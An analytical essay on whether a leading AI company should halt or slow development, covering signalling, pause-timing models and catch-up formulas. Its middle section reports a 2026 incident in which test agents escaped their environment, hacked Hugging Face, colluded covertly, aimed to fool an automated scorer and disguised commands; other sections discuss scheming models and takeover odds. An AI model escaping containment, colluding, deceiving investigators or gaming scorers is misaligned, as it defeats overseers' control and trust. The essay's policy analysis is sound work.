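A leader in AI will probably see dangerous behaviour months before its rivals do, and governments may never hear of it unless the leader tells them. Critch and Christiano both expected that demonstrations of the danger could win support for regulation. So a leader that hasn't solved alignment could use its position to convince others that the problem is real, and then stop, even if it loses the lead.

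### Evidence, access and cost

The easiest way for a company to convince people that its system is dangerous is to publish the evidence. This reaches everyone at once, including rivals' staff, but the company decides what to leave out. The company could also let a government or independent investigators examine the system and its records. They can look for what the company missed or hid, and study details that would be dangerous to publish. The company can take both steps and still compete to develop AI.

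If the leading AI company visibly stops development, it gives up revenue, investment and probably its lead. That makes a stop more credible than a warning, because a company that didn't believe its own warning would be unlikely to give up so much. Economists call this a costly signal.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's fear is genuine. If 90 percent of frightened companies would issue a warning, but so would 60 percent of companies that only wanted publicity or helpful rules, a warning raises the official's estimate to 60 percent. If 20 percent of frightened companies would drop out of the race, but only 1 percent of the others would, dropping out raises the estimate from 50 to 95 percent. Staying in the race lowers it only to 45 percent, since most frightened companies would stay in too.

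The stop shows only that the company is sincere. It could still be mistaken, so outsiders would want to see the evidence as well.

### Clymer's plan for Magma

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, sets out a plan for Magma, an imagined careful developer that might end up making this sacrifice. Magma is within a few months of the frontier in early 2025, and its only aim is to prevent AI, or people using AI, from taking power from democratic governments. Clymer assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research within three years, and that vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year.

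At first Magma develops AI about as fast as it can and lets safety work slow it by at most about 5 percent. Clymer argues that early systems pose little risk of extreme harm and that political will is too weak for one company's restraint to slow the others. Moving fast gives Magma money, chips, influence, AI that can help with safety research, and more convincing demonstrations of danger. Magma spends most of its safety budget preparing for later systems. It tells people about the risks, learns how to get reliable safety research out of AI, and works on security that could keep out state hackers.

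The balance changes once AI makes research on AI software about three times faster, a threshold he calls fairly arbitrary. Each further step is then more dangerous, and more capable models no longer make demonstrations much more convincing. Magma has to choose one of three outcomes:

| Outcome | What Magma does | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| A long coordinated pause | Stops together with the other leading developers, for more than about four months | Whenever such a pause could plausibly succeed |
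| Automated research | Hands its work to AI agents that are at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff | If a pause is unlikely and Magma probably won't be decisively overtaken |
| Self-destruction | Slows down alone, lets others overtake it, and spends much more on safety | If a pause is unlikely and Magma probably will be decisively overtaken |

Magma could self-destruct without closing the company. It could stop improving its models, move its chips and staff to alignment research, and lobby governments as hard as possible. Clymer thinks the sacrifice would help the lobbying, because it would counter the suspicion that a lagging company only wants time to catch up.

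He is only weakly confident in the rules for the second and third outcomes. His reasoning is that a company among the leaders keeps its influence and can still self-destruct later. A company six months behind may have only a few months before a reckless rival automates AI research completely, so it should use what it has while it can still affect the outcome.

Under these rules, a leader would not normally step back while it was ahead. But a commenter on the plan argues that only a leader's exit would be noticed, and that the others would react to a follower's exit with "confusion/pity" and keep going. If he is right, the companies that would lose the least by stopping are also the least likely to persuade anyone else. He guesses a 15 percent chance that the major actors would listen if OpenAI, then in the lead, announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, shut down and called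 for the government.

A leader's option to stop later is also worth less than it seems because, as Scott Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out, next year's AI will always be better at helping with alignment, so there will always be a reason to delay stopping for another year. If AI assistance accounts for most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace, the leading companies have probably passed Clymer's threshold, and his case for going at full speed no longer applies to them.

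### What OpenAI disclosed in July 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left their environment during an internal test of hacking ability, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule covering only public releases would not have applied to it.

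OpenAI gave up little by making the disclosure, because the story would probably have come out anyway. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and notified law enforcement before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

OpenAI took a larger risk when it let outsiders investigate. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research worked on its premises for six days. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), with a statement about what OpenAI had redacted.

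In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, lists what she had got wrong from the public account. She had expected a few agents acting separately, but about 1,200 had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. She had also thought they were trying to steal the test answers, but they already had a way to work those out, and most of the attackers wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

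Even this access had limits. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which the investigators did not examine. The investigators also used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to help analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, but Forlini (2026) found that it left some matters undisclosed.

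### What the disclosure changed

Some people have said the incident changed what they did or thought. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused some training, and Altman began to say that the world might have to pace AI development. He had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials by 29 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September, Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown.

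Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who also cited this incident when presenting the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to models that escape their guardrails. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), state lawmakers called recent reports of agents hacking companies and cheating on tests a "warning shot".

The disclosure had less to do with the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", although the letter appeared a week later, on 28 July. Its signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,134 signatories from the first day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and about 3 percent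 of OpenAI's signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The letter's text gives the automation of AI research as the reason for concern and doesn't mention the incident. Most of the signers' comments are about accelerating research or competition, though Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the breakout "a clear and undeniable warning sign". On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before the disclosure, Anthropic had asked for a way to coordinate a pause. The organisers had probably also started work before 21 July, since a week is little time to agree on a text and collect over 1,100 signatures at rival companies. The incident most likely brought attention and some additional signatures to a request that was already in preparation.

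The letter is a fairly weak signal of sincerity. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, so most of their employees risked little by signing, and 267 of the first signatories were anonymous. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, complained that the wording played down the danger. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thinks fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

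The letter may have been more useful for coordination. Alexander quotes Shakeel Hashim, editor of the publication Transformer, who thinks the letter's main purpose was to let people at each company know that the others might also stop if everyone did. A company's willingness to stop if the others do is no use to it while its rivals don't know about it.

The White House was harder to persuade. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't. The administration had begun restricting the release of powerful models before the July disclosure, in response to Anthropic's April demonstration of Mythos's hacking ability. These restrictions controlled who could use the models, not how fast companies developed them.

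### Resignations

An employee can send a costly signal without the company's agreement. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had helped train models, and said that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested and no longer had anything to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. His announcement had over 115 million views by the next day.

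According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He said he was leaving because of AI that improves itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Harici reports that he mentioned the July incident as a warning flare that made an agreement between American companies more feasible. The incident was therefore part of his argument, but it was not clearly the cause of his resignation.

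Giving up the shares made it hard to accuse Coxon of speaking for financial gain. But he presented no new test results, and Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had given much the same warning and received far less attention. The number of people who hear a warning is therefore a poor measure of the evidence behind it. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, while staying at Anthropic.

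David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. On 8 October, Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* urged safety-minded staff to quit. Bengio had been warning about these systems long before July, so the timing alone doesn't show that the incident prompted his appeal.

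If many people took this advice and resigned, the companies would lose skilled workers and the public would find the warnings harder to dismiss. But fewer people inside would look for the next dangerous behaviour or be willing to report it, and a company would be less likely to step back itself once its most worried employees had left. Resigning makes a researcher more credible now but gives up influence over later decisions, which is much like the choice Magma faces.

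### Why others may not follow

Demonstrating that an AI system is dangerous also reveals what it can do. Clymer counts this among the risks of Magma's own systems, since rivals may race harder once they know what is possible. Governments may race harder too. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", and proof that AI can break into a company's systems gives a government with that view another reason to hurry. A leader can reduce the problem by publishing what its system did wrong and showing the methods only to investigators. Disclosing that an agent falsifies its records, for example, would not make customers want it. In the July case, though, the misbehaviour was impressive hacking, so OpenAI could hardly disclose it without revealing the capability.

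Others may accept the evidence but decide that engineers can fix the problem. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run the test on machines with no internet connection. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, suspects that some of the models had received no alignment training. If so, the incident doesn't show that such training fails, and people who claim it does may look foolish later. Alexander accepts the caution but notes that Shlegeris is guessing about the training.

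Better isolation would probably have prevented this attack, but it would not have removed the agents' willingness to deceive, which the investigators found to be worse than the first reports suggested. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Platformer reports that the British AI Security Institute found that every model in a recent hacking study tried to cheat at least sometimes. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that no lab had a robust solution and that his own company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

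People may also be reassured because the attack did little harm. Alexander compares this to taking comfort in a mild cough that is the first symptom of cancer. The first case of a danger can show that the danger exists without showing how bad later cases will be.

Some investors also suspected that the company had something to gain. They called the talk of a slowdown an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the winners get rules that keep out competitors. Alexander replies that OpenAI would not invent an incident that made it pause its own training, provided that Altman was telling the truth about the pause. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, pointed out that OpenAI was trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders were warning about AI. OpenAI could answer that charge by supporting the audits, which would mean giving up much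 less than leaving the race.

If a leader did leave, Alexander expects AI progress would slow by less than 10 percent, and might speed up as its staff and chips moved to the new front-runner. The most careful company would also lose its influence, and its collapse would discourage others from listening to the same worries. He would rather the company stayed, promised publicly to stop if its competitors did, and lobbied for a joint slowdown. A commenter on Clymer's plan points out that a company could avoid some of these harms by spending its remaining money on safety instead of closing, which would keep some staff and chips from rivals at least until the money ran out. No leading company tried self-destruction in 2026, so that year's events test only the effects of publishing evidence and admitting investigators.

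A leader that waits for more persuasive evidence before acting may not get any. Cotra thinks the agents in July could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. Later systems may be better at hiding what they have done, and companies may be tempted to conceal what they find, so she is not sure there will be another warning as clear before it is too late.

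## The case against halting, and what a halt would be for

Opponents of halting AI development ask what people would do with the extra time. A leader that stops developing AI also stops improving the systems that could help make the next generation safe, so some opponents would instead use the lead for safety research, done largely by AI, and then continue development. Others argue that people would die because of the delay, and that a halt with no plan for ending it would only postpone the danger.

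### Spending the lead on safety work

In the alignment roadmap for Plan C, in which the leading company uses up its own lead, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen assume that a competitor would overtake the company within 1 to 12 months. The roadmap includes a late pause, which the company uses to prepare for going further.

At first the company develops AI as usual and prepares. Once AI has made the labour in AI research roughly three times faster, some systems may be capable enough to scheme, that is, to pretend to be aligned while pursuing other aims. These systems are also very useful for safety research, so the company puts them to work with safeguards in place. It stops raising their general capability when they could, in principle, run both AI research and safety research by themselves. It then uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and good at safety work, and hands over to them while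 some of the lead remains. They need the remaining time because they will have to make their own successors safe with rivals close behind.

The company would hand over strategic decisions and the management of outside dangers to AIs, along with the remaining safety research. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives two reasons for planning to do this: companies that insist on human decisions will find it harder and harder to compete, and people won't be able to control sufficiently capable systems. Greenblatt thinks it is safest to hand over to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires.

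The argument for pausing late is that a month produces more research when AI does most of it. Suppose AI systems at that stage let a company do ten times as much safety research as it could without them. A three-month pause would then produce as much as thirty months of research without AI, and using the same lead earlier would have produced much less. A late pause would also let researchers study systems close to the ones they fear.

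In response to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, Greenblatt put the overall chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 40 percent. If Anthropic led by three months, an optimistic case for the company, he thought the chance would still be around 20 percent. He thought a lead of two or three years, used well for safety, would lower it substantially, but he didn't expect anyone to get one. These estimates describe different situations, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of time alone.

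Others are more pessimistic about Plan C. Lifland estimates a 60 percent chance that it ends in takeover, and Greenblatt and Larsen write that takeover is arguably the most likely outcome, which is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's 20 percent. Greenblatt and Larsen would still go ahead in some dangerous situations because they expect the risk from everyone else to be higher. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months. The company also has to decide whether its AI systems are trustworthy before those systems have done most of the research that would help it tell.

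Another objection to stopping is that people learn to manage a technology by using it. Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher, complained that Plan A leaves too little room for trial and error. The AI Futures Project replies in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that slower development leaves more room, because companies have longer to gather evidence and governments longer to respond. This is a good answer for Plan A, under which people keep building new systems, but a weaker one for a complete halt, in which they could learn only from the systems they already had.

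### What a year of delay costs

A halt also delays whatever good AI could do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for decades, works out what this delay means for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise people's average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400.

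If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, a launch would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below about 97 percent. A 3 percent chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of about 40 years, which is roughly what people have left without superintelligence. But people can also wait while researchers make the launch safer, so the useful question is how long to wait.

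In the simplest version of the model, each person's yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent, before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best wait is then 9.4 years, which lowers the risk to 19 percent. An average person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50 percent with an immediate launch to 64 percent. Waiting 20 years would lower the risk to 6 percent, but more people would die before the launch, so the chance would be only 57 percent.

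*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits for other cases:

| Share of the risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
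| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when research is fast, and when research is very slow, waiting loses more lives than it saves unless the initial risk is extreme. Waits of more than ten years appear only where the risk is very high and research is slow but still makes some progress.

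Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, AGI is already available, and risk falls at 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 percent for five years, and at 2 percent after that. With moderate discounting of the future, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. He advises moving quickly towards AGI and being ready to slow down just before deploying it.

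So even this argument leaves a leader some reason to use its lead. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its lead by pausing, partly because such a pause is unlikely to become permanent. In his scenario, a lead of three to nine months would cover the most productive stretch of research. He is more wary of government-imposed halts. They could drive AI work into military programmes or less scrupulous countries, let better chips and algorithms accumulate until a sudden restart, or become permanent. If a halt came too early, people might also refuse to pause again when it mattered.

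However, the model places all the danger at launch, so it omits the risk from a misaligned AGI that its developer is still studying.

The results are also sensitive to the numbers assumed. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, and people value each later year of life 3 percent less than the one before, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

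Carlsmith thinks the model's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 percent and matches Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. The 2.5 percent rate assumes that a person's risk of dying never changes, but most people alive today will die decades from now. With 0.75 percent in the formula, the 9.4-year wait becomes 20 years. The best rate is probably between the two, because today's population would age during a long wait and die at a higher rate. For a wait of a few years, 0.75 percent is closer.

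Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In Bostrom's model, old and sick people gain the most from an early launch because they are the least likely to survive a wait. Häggström, who is 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people have different beliefs about the risk and may care more about their grandchildren than themselves. He also says that the analysis, which leaves out everyone not yet born, doesn't by itself support any policy.

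### When future generations count

Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people here would be "a morally glaring omission". If the main concern is whether humanity has a future, the downside of waiting is the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. He puts that chance at about 0.1 percent a year, or roughly 10 percent over a century.

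A year's delay gives a person alive today about a 0.75 percent chance of missing the benefits of safe superintelligence, and gives civilisation about a 0.1 percent chance. The true figure for people alive today is slightly lower, because those who die waiting might not have survived the launch either. If the AI risk is 20 percent, for example, 0.75 percent becomes 0.6 percent. Delay is therefore worthwhile if another year of research cuts the risk from AI by more than roughly 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. Carlsmith thinks research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

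People can also use the test to decide when to stop waiting. If the AI risk is 20 percent and a year of research removes a twentieth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point. If the risk is down to 1 percent, removing a twentieth lowers it by only 0.05 points, and the year's delay isn't worth it even for civilisation. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with advocates who would halt AI over a risk of 1 percent or less without asking how fast it was falling, or who would require something like a formal proof of safety before lifting a halt.

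Applying the formula to both groups shows how much the choice matters. Each row below assumes that the risk starts at 50 percent and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The last row also assumes that safe superintelligence would end the other threats to civilisation.

| Whose interests count | Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 9 years | 19% |
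| People alive now, at the current death rate | 0.75% | 20 years | 6% |
| Civilisation as a whole | 0.1% | 38 years | 1% |

Nobody should take the 38 years literally, because research probably won't keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk for that long. Carlsmith guesses that a wise and well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble from humanity's point of view. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. A leader that cared mainly about its own citizens or staff might therefore end a halt sooner than is best for humanity, even if it agreed with everyone else about the danger.

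The yearly risk of 0.1 percent may also be too low for a world with advanced AI. If AI made it easier to engineer a pandemic and the yearly risk rose to 1 percent, research would have to reduce AI risk ten times as fast to justify the delay. This is Carlsmith's biggest doubt about a halt of several years. It is also a reason to pause early, before such systems exist, whereas Greenblatt and Bostrom advise pausing late.

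### If alignment stays unsolved

In all these calculations, research reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) includes the case in which it doesn't. The model separates the danger of moving to more capable systems from the danger of living with the ones that exist. A pause suspends the first danger but not the second, which continues at a rate of w per month. If research adds to safety knowledge at a rate of m per month, a pause of δ months adds this much exposure:

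w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

The fraction measures the pause in effective months, which are fewer than calendar months when research makes the existing systems safer during the pause. If m is 0.1, for example, a twelve-month pause adds only about seven months' worth of exposure, and the knowledge gained also protects people after development resumes. If m is zero, all twelve months count and nothing is safer afterwards, so the pause makes matters slightly worse.

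That result depends on the developer resuming exactly the path it had left. A halt that everyone kept permanently would avoid the danger of the next step. Someone who expects alignment research to fail could therefore still favour a halt, but would need another way to end it or a way to make it permanent.

| Way out | What people would have to do | How long the halt would have to last |
|---|---|---|
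| Enhance biological intelligence | Develop the method, create the enhanced people, and let them solve alignment | Probably more than a decade |
| Emulate human brains | Copy brains into computers and have the copies do the research | Perhaps 3 to 5 years with powerful AI and a vast budget, much longer without |
| Build a different kind of AI | Invent, train and test a new design | Unknown |
| Pause indefinitely | Enforce the halt until somebody finds a solution | No fixed length |
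| Give up superintelligence | Enforce the halt permanently | Forever |

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour enhancing human intelligence, because they think alignment needs researchers smarter than today's geniuses. Carlsmith expects this to take a long time. AI could help scientists find a method, but the enhanced people would still be few and would think at the speed of biological brains. Methods that work on embryos would also require waiting for children to grow up. Enhanced people might also seek power or have values that others don't share, as people worry AI might.

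Whole brain emulation, as in Arbital's example of fifty researchers copied into computers, could be faster. The copies would have to be detailed enough to preserve each person's abilities and motives. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap includes a guess, with very low confidence, that powerful AI and up to trillions of dollars could produce such copies in 3 to 5 years, but describes doing so within a Plan C lead as almost hopeless. Carlsmith thinks trustworthy emulations are still quite far away. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem, so a much larger effort could make a big difference. A halt meant to end this way would have to leave fairly powerful AI and plenty of compute in use, first for the research and then to run the emulations.

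Bengio's Scientist AI is one example of a different kind of AI. Carlsmith suggests that partial progress in neuroscience might also help developers build systems that think more like people, without copying anyone's brain. Neither approach has a reliable timetable. Bostrom places work on fundamentally new designs in the last and slowest stage of research, when the risk falls by only 2 percent a year. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at that rate, then under his formula launching at once is best for people alive today, but waiting more than a century is best for civilisation as a whole.

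An indefinite pause, such as Plan S, doesn't commit anyone to a particular solution. People could use the time to prepare for advanced AI in other ways, or to decide whether they want it at all. But governments would have to maintain the halt through changes of leadership, withdrawals and improvements in algorithms. Carlsmith thinks a halt of several decades could fail because algorithms are hard to restrict, though a halt of a few years might not.

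If everyone gave up superintelligence for good, nobody would need to align it, but civilisation would still face other dangers. If those dangers had a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years, unless people found other ways to reduce the risk. Carlsmith believes that giving up superintelligence forever would be a serious mistake, and that it won't be possible because no real halt would stop everyone from building it.

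The quickest of these ways out takes years, and the present American lead is nine months at most. If a leader doesn't expect to solve alignment in time, it will not reach any of them by stopping unless others stop too. Its lead would be useful mainly for persuading or forcing them to do so.

### Whether research and approval should continue

Carlsmith thinks a halt should leave room for alignment research on real AI systems, including research that AI does itself, and should include a way to approve further development once it is safe enough. His main reason is that halts probably won't last for decades, and *AI 2040* ranks Plan S below Plan A for the same reason. He also expects governments to be more willing to accept a halt if it includes a plan for ending it and lets people use harmless AI in the meantime.

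He has in mind a series of checkpoints. Before each new level of capability, a developer would have to meet a safety standard, and officials would weigh the benefits and drawbacks of waiting longer. They might lower the standard if a secret project was catching up, since an approved project with imperfect safeguards could be better than an unapproved one with none.

Approval is much harder to organise between countries than within one. An American company can show its methods to an American regulator without its competitors seeing them. An international body would include people from rival countries, and the United States would probably assume that anything it submitted would reach China. A secret Chinese project could then use those methods, which would shorten how long the halt would be safe. The leader could publish its methods, as in Plan A, but Carlsmith expects security officials to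 find that very hard to accept.

A complete stop is simpler, as Plan A concedes in discussing Plan S, and governments would not have to show one another their best methods. Some supporters of a complete stop also think that alignment research on today's kind of AI is bound to fail, or that it would lead to discoveries that make AI more capable. If they are right, allowing the research would shorten the halt and gain nothing. Few detailed plans go this far, though, and even MIRI's draft treaty allows exceptions.

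Carlsmith replies that enhancing human researchers first would probably only postpone the problem, because those researchers would eventually have to work on real AI systems and would need rules for research and approval too. He accepts that anything more complicated than a complete stop might be unworkable at first, and that a complete stop could still be worthwhile if the danger was extreme. Governments could therefore begin with a complete stop and add research and approval once inspections worked. They could wait if the halt was likely to last thirty years, but if they expected only three, they would need to start the research immediately.

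## How long a leader that stops alone stays ahead

When a leader stops and its rivals continue, how long it stays ahead depends on the size of its lead and on how fast the follower moves with nobody ahead to learn from. Most published comparisons measure only the lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that anyone planning a slowdown should instead ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down.

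*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, proposes a way to calculate how long a leader that stops will stay ahead. Gan finds that it stays ahead for longer than the lead it had when it stopped, perhaps twice as long, because some of the follower's speed comes from the leader.

### Why the follower slows down

A follower that catches up through diffusion rather than its own research needs something to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal.

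In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. Suppose both sides gain 10 points a month on some scale of capability, and the follower gets 2 of its 10 points from its own research and 8 from diffusion. The leader then stops while it is 60 points ahead, which is a raw lead of six months.

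| Months after the stop | Gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.02 |

After six months the follower is still 19 points behind, and it needs about six more to close the rest.

### The formula

G is the gap, and G₀ is its size when the leader stops. The follower gains *a* points per month from its own research, and diffusion closes the gap by δG points per month, where δ is 8/60, or 0.133, in the example. The gap therefore shrinks at a rate of *a* + δG points per month.

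The gap closes at a speed of a + δG, which equals δ × (G + a/δ). The sum G + a/δ therefore shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, and after t months it has fallen to (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt). The follower catches up when G reaches zero, which is when the sum equals a/δ. In the example, a/δ is 15, so the sum has to fall from 75 to 15, a factor of five.

In general, the factor is 1 + u, where u = δG₀/a is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. The catch-up time T* is how long the sum takes to fall by that factor:

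T* = ln(1 + u)/δ

In the example, u is 4 and T* is ln(5)/0.133, or 12.1 months.

If the follower was keeping pace before the stop, the raw lead is the gap divided by the follower's speed, G₀/(a + δG₀). This equals G₀/[a(1 + u)]. Dividing T* by it gives a ratio that depends only on u:

T*/raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

As u approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1, so a follower that copies nothing catches up in a time equal to the raw lead. The table gives the formula's results for three raw leads within the range of estimates for late 2026.

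| u | Share of progress from diffusion | Ratio | 3-month raw lead | 6-month raw lead | 9-month raw lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 1 | 50% | 1.39 | 4.2 months | 8.3 months | 12.5 months |
| 4 | 80% | 2.01 | 6.0 months | 12.1 months | 18.1 months |

A leader still doesn't extend its lead by letting others copy it. For a given raw lead, a follower that copies more must be doing less research of its own, and it needs that research to finish catching up. Reducing either the copying or the research delays the follower. With a six-month raw lead and a 12-month catch-up time, Gan calculates that a 10 percent cut to either one adds about 0.6 months. In a fuller version of the model, halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5.

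### Where the twelve months come from

The fuller version allows research to accelerate. It starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, and the most important ones are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lead | 6 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
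| Catch-up time | 12 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Time from start to end at full speed | 18 months | Judgement of the AI Futures Project |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of compute on research | Four times the compute doubles the speed | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of better AI on research | Ten times faster at the end than at the start, for the same compute | Gan's assumption |
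| Diffusion | Closes 10.6% of the gap a month | Calculated from the rows above |
| Diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress | 81% | Calculated from the rows above |
| Follower's own research speed | 13% of the leader's at the same capability and date | Calculated from the rows above |

Gan assumed that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up, then calculated that 81 percent of Chinese progress would have to come from diffusion for that to be true. Nobody has derived the 12 months from a measurement of diffusion.

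The implied diffusion share varies a lot with the raw lead. If the catch-up time is still 12 months, the simple formula gives a share of 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in early December. For that lead to last a year, 98 percent of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion, which is hard to believe. But a six-month lead is also defensible. In the comments on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a reader points out that the same model came out exactly six months after the first American model to beat its score on Epoch's index.

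The catch-up time falls steeply as the follower's compute rises. If the follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. It takes less than six months because compute has kept growing, so the follower has more compute than the leader had when it made the same progress.

A company that stopped alone would be in much the same position. An American rival with equal compute that was two months behind would catch up in about 1.8 months, according to Gan's equation. Diffusion to China also wouldn't decline, because Chinese companies could keep learning from the American developers that hadn't stopped. The 12-month figure applies to a country whose companies all stop together.

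### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead much longer. If it advances at a steady pace ν, the gap stops changing when that pace equals the follower's speed, a + δG. The gap therefore settles at:

G* = (ν − a)/δ

If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower advances through its own research (ν ≥ a), the follower never overtakes it. If the leader moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the process first.

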